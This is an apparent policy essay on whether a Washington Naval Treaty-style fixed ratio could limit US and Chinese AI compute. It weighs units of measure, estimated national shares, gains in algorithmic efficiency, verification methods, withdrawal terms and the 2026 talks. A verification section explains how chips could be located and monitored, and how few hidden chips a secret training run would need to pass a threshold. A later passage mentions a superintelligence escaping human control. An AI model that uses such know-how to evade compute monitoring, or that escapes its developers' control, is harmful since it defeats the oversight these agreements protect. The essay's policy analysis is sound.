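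Inspectors can count chips, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that fewer than twenty factories make the advanced ones. But a limit on the number of chips would count a weak chip the same as a strong one. Nvidia's H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's 910C, the best Chinese chip when Phillips-Robins and Tan compared them. Newer chips also tend to be more powerful. According to *AI chips*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more of one type of AI chip in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of those shipments doubled. A country held to a fixed number of chips could therefore keep gaining computing power by replacing old chips with newer ones.

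The parties would also have to define an AI chip. The United States had to revise its definition for export controls, and Scher and Thiergart warn that someone might one day link large numbers of gaming chips to train a model. Chip designs change much faster than warship designs did, so any definition would soon need revising.

Analysts usually measure total computing capacity by converting different chips into "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses 16-bit arithmetic instead. The two definitions can give the same chip different values, so negotiators would have to choose one.

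This is probably the best available unit for a national ratio, but it leaves out memory, the speed of connections between chips, and software. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where raw speed usually matters most. It can be badly misleading for inference. Epoch AI found that in the year to late 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of rated capacity could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier, and a limit on rated capacity would have missed that gain.

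**Training FLOP** measures how much arithmetic went into one model. It suits a uniform threshold but is a poor measure of national strength, because a country could train hundreds of models just under the limit or run one model on millions of chips. A ratio would need an annual limit on each country's total training FLOP. The unit is also unsettled, since Miotti counted 32-bit operations and the 2025 draft mainly counts 16-bit ones.

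An agreement could limit electric power, since large data centres need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. But a power limit would favour whichever side has the more efficient chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia uses 170 megawatts to provide 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. By the figures in Scher and Thiergart, a data centre of H100s needs about 1.2 kilowatts per chip, so at equal power it would have about 75 per cent more computing capacity. Chips also deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year as the year before, so compute under a fixed power limit would more than double in two years. A further problem is that most data-centre power in 2024 went to uses other than AI.

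**Measured capability.** Governments care most about what AI systems can do, and Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit that directly. They chose FLOP instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so an evaluator can find that a model is over the limit only after it exists. Capability is also harder to divide than a fleet, because nobody has defined three-fifths of the ability to write software or design a virus.

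All five units are also harder to assign to one country than warships were. A battleship belonged to the government that commanded it, but private companies own most AI chips and can put them in one country and rent them to customers in another. Epoch AI notes that American rules generally allow Chinese customers to use cloud computing abroad, subject to some restrictions. A chip in Malaysia that belongs to an American company and runs a Chinese model could count towards any of three national totals. A national total also does not show how much computing power the leading developers have. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of 2025.

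### American and Chinese shares

Every recent estimate shows a much wider gap than 5:3. The table compares estimates that differ in what they count. It also includes the naval ratio and a hypothetical scenario.

| Source | United States | China | Chinese units for every 5 American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval ratio, 1922 (Japan in place of China) | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 500 large systems, to early 2025 | 75% | 15% | 1 |
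| Phillips-Robins and Tan, April 2026 | 9 to 12 | 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, chips by destination since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 0.7 |
| Scher and Thiergart, hypothetical scenario | about 80% | at most 20% | at most 1.25 |

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only the systems in its dataset. The newest figures, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, draw on customs records and include chips made in China. They put China at about 14 per cent of the American total, whereas the Washington treaty allowed Japan 60 per cent of the American tonnage in capital ships.

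If negotiators based the limits on existing strength, as Hughes did, China would have to accept a share, relative to the United States, between one-seventh and one-quarter of what Japan received in 1922. If they instead copied the 5:3 ratio and capped American compute at its current level, China could multiply its compute at least fourfold before reaching its limit, so the limit would not restrain China for some time.

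The counts are also much less certain than the naval ones of 1921. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to China, or 5.5 per cent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which presents the ownership data, cautions that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not match their real performance. But the count also leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. Adding the middle estimate raises China's share to about 9 per cent, and the full range gives 7 to 13 per cent.

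Estimates of Chinese production differ just as widely. The American government estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 800,000. If all the chips were 910Cs, the difference would be about 450,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of China's estimated total. The Federal Reserve (2026) advises readers to treat the Chinese figures in its charts as lower bounds because so little information is available.

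Changing the unit matters as much as correcting the count. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data but measures China's share in gigawatts of power, and gets about 11 per cent, twice the share in H100-equivalents. If the agreement froze each side's existing holdings, Chinese negotiators would do better to argue for a limit in H100-equivalents, because neither side could then gain computing capacity by switching to more efficient chips. If the agreement instead used today's shares to set a permanent ratio, measuring in power would give China a larger share.

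The date of the count would matter too. Epoch AI reports that new computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, roughly 60 per cent of all the compute ever sold is less than a year old, so a freeze based on last year's count would force countries to switch off most of their chips. The parties would also have to decide whether to count chips on order, as Hughes counted half-built ships. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, which have the same rated speed as H100s. Counting those would roughly double China's total, though American companies have large orders too.

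It is unclear whether China would gain from a freeze now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. On that forecast, a freeze would protect China from falling further behind. Europe 2031 assumes instead that China's share of AI power capacity will rise from 11 to 15 per cent by 2031, a gain that a freeze would prevent.

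### Why a fixed ratio of chips would not fix the balance

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. A country with better methods gets more from each chip, so the gap in capability between two countries can widen or narrow even if the ratio of their chips is fixed.

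A short calculation shows by how much. Let *R* be the leader's chips divided by the follower's, let *g* be the yearly growth in efficiency, and let *L* be the number of years by which the follower's methods lag. After *t* years, the leader's efficiency has grown by a factor of *g*ᵗ. The follower is using the methods the leader had *L* years earlier, so its efficiency has grown by *g*ᵗ⁻ᴸ. Dividing one by the other gives *g*ᴸ, whatever the value of *t*, and therefore:

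effective ratio = *R* × *g*ᴸ

With a lag of four months, *L* is one-third of a year. The chip ratio must then be multiplied by about 1.4 if *g* = 3, and by about 1.8 if *g* = 6. The estimate of 3 is based on research from 2024, and progress may have sped up or slowed down since then. The value of 6 only illustrates a faster rate.

| Follower's lag in methods | 10:1 in chips, *g* = 3 | 10:1 in chips, *g* = 6 | 5:3 in chips, *g* = 3 | 5:3 in chips, *g* = 6 |
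|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10:1 | 10:1 | 5:3 | 5:3 |
| 4 months | 14:1 | 18:1 | 5:2.1 | 5:1.7 |
| 7 months | 19:1 | 28:1 | 5:1.6 | 5:1.1 |
| 12 months | 30:1 | 60:1 | 5:1 | 5:0.5 |

Finke assumes that the United States leads China by seven months, and in 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated the lead at about six. Both figures measure the gap between the two countries' models, which exists partly because American developers have more chips. The lag in methods alone is therefore probably shorter, and using seven months for *L* would count the chip advantage twice. The lag could even be negative if a shortage of chips pushed Chinese developers to find better methods first. With a four-month Chinese lead in methods and *g* = 3, a 10:1 ratio in chips would act like a 7:1 ratio.

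The effective ratio would stay the same if the lag did, but no agreement on chips could keep the lag constant. Suppose the follower began seven months behind and caught up completely while both sides kept to 10:1. At *g* = 3, the leader's effective advantage would fall from 19:1 to 10:1 without either country adding a chip. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Google researchers published that design in 2017, but if one country made a similar discovery and kept it secret, its effective advantage would become 7.2 times larger until the other found it too.

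The formula assumes that better methods multiply every chip's effective compute by the same factor, although some methods help only with very large training runs. Also, a tenfold advantage in effective compute does not make a country's models ten times as capable or its armed forces ten times as strong.

The naval treaty restricted the rebuilding of old battleships, and Scher and colleagues propose that an AI agreement could similarly restrict research into better methods. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, but a ban on research would still be much harder to define than a ban on bigger guns. Miotti's draft would instead lower the training threshold. To cancel out a threefold annual gain from better methods, the parties would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds each year, from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 10²² after four years. The cuts would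 hold back the most capable permitted model but wouldn't address a difference in methods between two countries.

### What could compensate the side that is behind?

The main concession Japan received for accepting 60 per cent was the freeze on Pacific fortifications. Writers on AI have suggested several equivalents, mostly in a sentence or two.

The fullest example is a hypothetical story in Scher and Thiergart. In the story, by early 2026 an American company has built a system that can do almost any office job remotely, and the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to develop much more powerful ones, and threatens war. The two governments agree that the United States will develop AI slowly and that China will check that it does. Because China has so little compute, most of the monitoring takes place in the United States.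 China might also receive the previous generation of AI models, or a direct share of the resulting economic growth.

Older American models may be of little use to China. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and the models on offer are a year old, China already has better ones. The offer is valuable only if the models are less than seven months old, or if China could not run enough of its own. Its value also depends on how China receives the models, because China could keep a copy on its own computers, but an American company could cut off access through the cloud. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a company that disabled the affected models for all users because it could not quickly restrict access by nationality.

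A share of the economic gains would be easier to adjust, since the parties could raise the percentage until the follower was satisfied. But they would first have to agree on how much growth was due to AI, which economists would dispute. The US Congress would also have to keep approving the payments. Miotti's draft commits the parties only to work in good faith towards sharing the benefits of safe AI. The 2025 draft offers members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It also gives China the same veto as the United States, and China might value that formal equality in itself.

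Extra chips could also compensate the follower. Under the formula, the follower's allowance would have to be about 1.44 times as large to offset a four-month lag at *g* = 3. A 10:1 ratio would become about 7:1, and 5:3 would become 5:4.3. The follower could keep the extra chips even if relations worsened, so they would be more dependable than payments or cloud access. For the same reason, the leader could not easily take them back if the follower caught up in methods.

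## Would a country that is behind in AI accept such a limit and keep to it?

Japan accepted a 60 per cent ratio because its leaders expected to do worse without a treaty, and because the fleet they kept was nearly large enough to defend home waters. They could also see for themselves whether the other navies were obeying the limits, and they would have two years' warning if one of them left the treaty. These conditions hold only in part for AI between the United States and China in late 2026. A national compute ratio, the design closest to 5:5:3, is easier to check than a uniform threshold but meets the other conditions less well.

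### Does China expect to fall further behind?

Fear of losing an arms race did much to persuade the Japanese navy to accept a limit. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) prints the reply that senior naval officers in Tokyo sent Katō Tomosaburō when he consulted them about the American terms. They still called 70 per cent "absolutely mandatory", but they accepted a lower ratio because they expected a much fiercer race if the conference failed and conceded that Japan could not match American numbers. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) reports that Austen Chamberlain, the British chancellor of the exchequer, thought Britain would lose a race too. President Harding was ready to use this fear. A month before the conference, he told a friendly journalist that he would talk "sweetly and patiently" at first, but that the United States would race if the others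 refused.

China's position in chips is weaker than Japan's was in ships. It has roughly a tenth of American computing capacity, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to shrink relative to Nvidia's. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, over the objections of two Chinese ministries, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Chinese companies had used such access to rent computing abroad that they could not buy. Four days later President Donald Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

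An American threat to keep building is also more believable now than in 1921. Congress would have had to pay for Harding's battleships, whereas private companies buy most of the American chips. But those companies still need data centres to house the chips, and KJZZ reports that voters from both parties opposed unchecked data-centre growth in the November midterm elections.

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the chip counts suggest. Finke puts them about seven months behind. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, noted that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, two leading American models, had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and it expected Chinese models to have comparable abilities soon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that China was close enough to believe it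 could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Katō, by contrast, no longer believed Japan could catch up by the time he reached Washington.

China's purchases of foreign chips are harder to interpret. A government that feared falling permanently behind would presumably buy every chip it could. The United States has licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, but *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the licensed chips were still not shipping. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers, who he said were trying to develop their own chips and were "probably many years behind". His account does not fit earlier reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, and he had an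 interest in making the American lead look safe. If he is right, though, China is relying on its own chip industry, as a country would if it did not expect to stay behind.

China can also put pressure on the United States in a way that Japan, which depended on American steel and loans, could not. China is a major supplier of rare earths, and DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that China had suspended its export controls on them only until November 2026.

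Chinese leaders can therefore expect to stay behind in chips for years and still hope to catch up in models. A fixed chip ratio would protect them from a decline they may not expect, but they would have to give up some of that hope in return. They would have more reason to accept the ratio if the chip shortage began to visibly hold back their models.

### Would any share of compute be enough for defence?

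The Japanese navy could estimate how many ships it needed, because distance weakened an attacking fleet. A cyberattack loses no strength with distance, and nobody has an equivalent of the navy's three-to-two rule for AI. Whether a tenth of the leader's compute could keep a country safe depends on how AI gives one country power over another.

A country that is behind in AI might accept a lower limit if it could still deter the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project by cyberattack or, if that failed, strike its data centres. This threat would discourage every state from trying. If they are right, China needs missiles, hackers and good intelligence about American projects much more than it needs a particular share of chips. It could accept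 a 10:1 ratio, much as a country with a few hundred nuclear weapons that would survive an attack can deter one with thousands. But the rivals would have to notice the project in time and be willing to risk a war over it.

Scher and colleagues describe a process that would make any smaller share dangerous. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, each generation could help to build the next, and within months or a few years the result could be far beyond human ability. They cite independent experts whose median dates for reaching that threshold range from 2028 to 2033. Trump did not mention this mechanism, but he reached a similar conclusion on 20 November 2026: "whoever wins SI wins", as quoted by Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI.)

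The formula in the previous section assumed that both countries' methods improve at the same rate. If AI systems do the research, the country with more chips can run more of them, and its methods may improve faster. Let *g*₁ be the leader's yearly growth in efficiency and *g*₂ the follower's. If the two start with equally good methods and a chip ratio of *R*, then after *t* years:

effective ratio = *R* × (*g*₁/*g*₂)ᵗ

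The table assumes that the leader's methods improve sixfold a year and the follower's threefold. Both rates are only illustrations.

| Years under the agreement | 10:1 in chips | 5:3 in chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10:1 | 5:3 |
| 1 | 20:1 | 5:1.5 |
| 2 | 40:1 | 5:0.8 |
| 3 | 80:1 | 5:0.4 |

At these rates, even Japan's share would not protect the follower for long. The gap stops widening if the follower can copy the leader's methods. If it always copied them after seven months, a 10:1 advantage in chips would level off at an overall advantage of about 28:1. So the disagreement depends largely on how much extra chips speed up research and how quickly new methods spread. China's models have stayed close behind despite its shortage of chips, so copying and independent discovery have evidently worked well until now. They may work less well if AI systems make the discoveries inside a few closely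 guarded companies.

A uniform threshold would reduce this problem but not eliminate it, because the leading country would still have more chips for running AI systems that do research. Scher and colleagues therefore have good reason to restrict the research as well.

China could use one of Bessent's own arguments against any limit that kept its models behind. According to Frudd, Bessent said the best American defence against attacks using Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. If a country needs the best models to defend itself, China would also be unsafe in second place.

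### What could inspectors check?

Navies could count each other's battleships without inspectors, but AI chips are small enough to smuggle in a suitcase, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are used for.

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few factories make the chips and developers are getting better at distributed training, which joins chips at several sites into what is in effect one large data centre. Inspectors could start at once if governments let them in. They would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

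Chips could also report their location. Servers in known places would send signals to a chip and time its replies. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could fake the chip's location.

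Verifying what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could rerun some of the listed jobs to see whether the results matched. They would need a computing site that both countries trusted not to leak secrets, which does not yet exist. Another method is to limit the connections between chips, because chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips running a finished one. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. That connection would be fast enough to answer users' questions in text but too slow for the group to join a large training run efficiently.

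Scher and Thiergart also describe a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside each chip, save copies of the chip's memory and control which other chips it could work with. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other methods they describe needed years of research first.

A secret training run would need surprisingly few chips. The figures below use the same speed and price for H100s as the previous section.

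| Hidden H100s | Cost of the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 5 years |
| 100 | $3 million | 10 months |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 1 month |
| 5,000 | $156 million | 6 days |

If Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggling is right, China could break the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in a month by hiding and using one in every 660 of the chips already smuggled in. This explains why Scher and colleagues want inspectors at every site with more than sixteen H100s.

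A national compute ratio is much less sensitive to hidden chips, because a thousand of them would add only about 0.1 per cent to China's total. China would have to hide a hundred thousand or more to change the balance noticeably, and their power supply and cooling would be hard to conceal. However, the parties would first need a joint count, because the high estimate of smuggled chips is more than five times the low one. A ratio would be easier to verify than a threshold but would do less to prevent any one dangerous model.

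Inspectors would have the most trouble detecting better AI methods, which leave no hardware to count. Scher and Thiergart suggest interviews and whistleblower protections. These might work in the United States, where AI researchers often speak in public, but they would be riskier for an employee in China. Maurer and Maurer compare China's secrecy about its nuclear forces with Japan's concealment of its battleship building in the late 1930s. American companies would also object to Chinese inspectors near their most valuable models.

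### How much warning would there be?

When Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, the other parties had two years before the limits ended, and no navy could build a new battleship quickly after that. The treaty had also required navies to scrap existing battleships. An agreement that only stopped large training runs would leave the chips in place, so a country that quit could resume training quickly.

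| Task | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Build a battleship, by the 1922 treaty's replacement rules | 3 years |
| Build a gigawatt-scale data centre, fastest current plan | 12 months |
| Build a leading data centre, fastest so far | 4 months |
| Train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on 200,000 existing H100s | 15 days |
| Train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP on 20,000 existing H100s | 1.5 days |

The data-centre times come from Finke. The training times exclude preparing data and software, but a government that planned to withdraw could do this work while still a member.

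Both countries could restart quickly, but the United States would restart with about ten times as many chips. Four months' warning, or even a year's, would not give China time to make up the difference. China would therefore have a strong reason to stay in the agreement, and just as much reason to fear that the United States would leave. It might reasonably insist that the United States destroy some of its chips, as the naval powers scrapped ships. The parties could also remove the fast connections between chips. Finke mentions a stronger safeguard described by other writers, in which each country's computing infrastructure needs a key held by the other country, which can halt it by withholding the key.

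In a paper he presented at a machine-learning conference workshop in July 2026, Finke discusses how an AI agreement should end, assuming that China and the members of NATO have signed it. He judges possible conditions for relaxing the limit mainly by whether they measure the danger accurately, but also by whether the parties can verify them, how far they preserve national sovereignty, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent.

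No condition does well on all four criteria. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it may arrive when AI is no safer. Progress in safety research would be a more accurate guide, but experts disagree on how much is enough. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could withdraw on four months' notice if it cited extraordinary events.

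He chose four months' notice with a particular case in mind. If a country outside the agreement had obtained enough chips to match the limit and was starting to build the data centre, the members would need to be free of the limit before that country finished. But members may also fear that one of them will leave, which is a reason for long notice like that in the 1922 treaty. Between the United States and China, this is probably the greater worry.

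If no one outside the agreement could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw, partly because of the "relative success" of the Washington treaty. But that treaty let any member end it without giving a reason once the minimum term was over, so its record supports a long fixed term more than a treaty with no exit. Because they needed no reason, the naval powers also avoided a kind of dispute that Finke describes. North Korea had to cite extraordinary events when it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many governments still do not recognise its withdrawal.

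He correctly gives the treaty's minimum term as around 14 years, but then wrongly says that Japan gave notice "at the end of the 24-year period". Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, less than thirteen years after signing, and the whole treaty lasted less than fifteen. He may have meant 14, but that would also be wrong, because Japan gave notice two years before the minimum term ended. The error matters because a limit that had lasted 24 years would be much better evidence that unequal agreements endure.

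### Two warnings from writers on nuclear arms

Maurer and Maurer, who teach at American military colleges, write about the chances of limiting Chinese and Russian nuclear weapons. They conclude that major arms agreements have depended on rivals' "apprehension of American power". They argue that this fear brought Japan to sign in 1922, and that its navy turned against the limits once the fear had faded. They therefore want the United States to strengthen its forces first, including in AI. They expect China to refuse nuclear limits until its arsenal has caught up.

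Supporters of an AI agreement could reply that a uniform threshold would give China equality in training from the first day. They could add that an AI system, unlike a battleship, might escape the control of the country that built it. Wang, now chief AI officer at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humans keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A government that shared this fear would have a reason to accept limits however strong its rival was. Building up before accepting limits would also mean developing the systems that the agreement was meant to prevent.

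These are good replies if Chinese leaders fear losing control. If they mainly fear American superiority, Maurer and Maurer's explanation of 1922 probably applies, and China will consider limits only when it believes it is losing.

Maurer and Maurer also point out that no free press or public opinion in China would push the government to negotiate, as taxpayers pushed all three governments to in 1921. The lack of domestic pressure could also make an unequal limit easier to accept. Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, would not have to defend it against an opposition party and hostile newspapers, as Hamaguchi did in 1930, but no one at home would be able to hold him to it.

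Costlow, an analyst and former Pentagon official, argues that arms control usually ratifies what governments have already decided. Katō said before the conference that he had no chance of building the eight-eight fleet and wanted to scrap it "when given a chance". Since 1919 Britain had planned its forces on the assumption that it would fight no great war for ten years. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has made a comparable decision about AI.

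A country or company may still want to stop only if its rivals do, and an agreement helps in exactly that case. Some AI companies describe themselves this way. Finke reports that at the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. Their governments would have to want the same, and according to Frudd, Trump has told reporters that he does not want rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

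Costlow also warns that a limit in one area moves competition into others, as the naval treaty moved it into cruisers. An AI agreement that capped training would encourage both countries to run existing models on more chips and to look for better methods. Supporters can answer that this is an improvement if the remaining competition is less dangerous. But the countries would have to extend the limits quickly. The naval powers took eight years to agree on cruisers, and if efficiency tripled each year, a chip could do more than 6,000 times as much after eight years.

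Costlow's most serious charge is that the treaty weakened deterrence. Congress and Parliament delayed building even the ships the treaty allowed, partly because they expected further cuts, and this gave Japan a temporary advantage. A Japanese government paper of September 1941 warned that American naval strength would surpass Japan's after the following autumn, and Japan attacked that December. Costlow does not claim that the treaty caused the war, and the limits had expired five years before it. Supporters of an AI agreement could avoid part of this mistake by continuing to pay for cyber defence and safety research while the limits lasted. They have a weaker answer to the danger that a country will attack because it sees its chances shrinking, though a continued race could also create that danger.

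Costlow's other lessons are easier for them to accept. He finds that the ability to produce weapons matters as well as the existing stock, and their proposals already cover chip factories. He also finds that arms control seldom improves relations between hostile powers, but an agreement to avoid a shared danger could succeed without improving them.

### The talks of 2026

The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but neither has proposed limits on compute. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared.

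Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round in the United States in September. Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' announcements, which match closely except that the American text calls the technology "super intelligence".

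They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day Trump announced that the two would create "joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA found no mention of this understanding in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the second round of the dialogue would be on 27 November.

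*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely subjects for the November talks: how to grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how soon, and how to bring in other countries. Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump is willing to hold the talks partly because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead.

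Even the incident channel requires domestic reporting rules first. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents before the two could agree on which to tell each other about.
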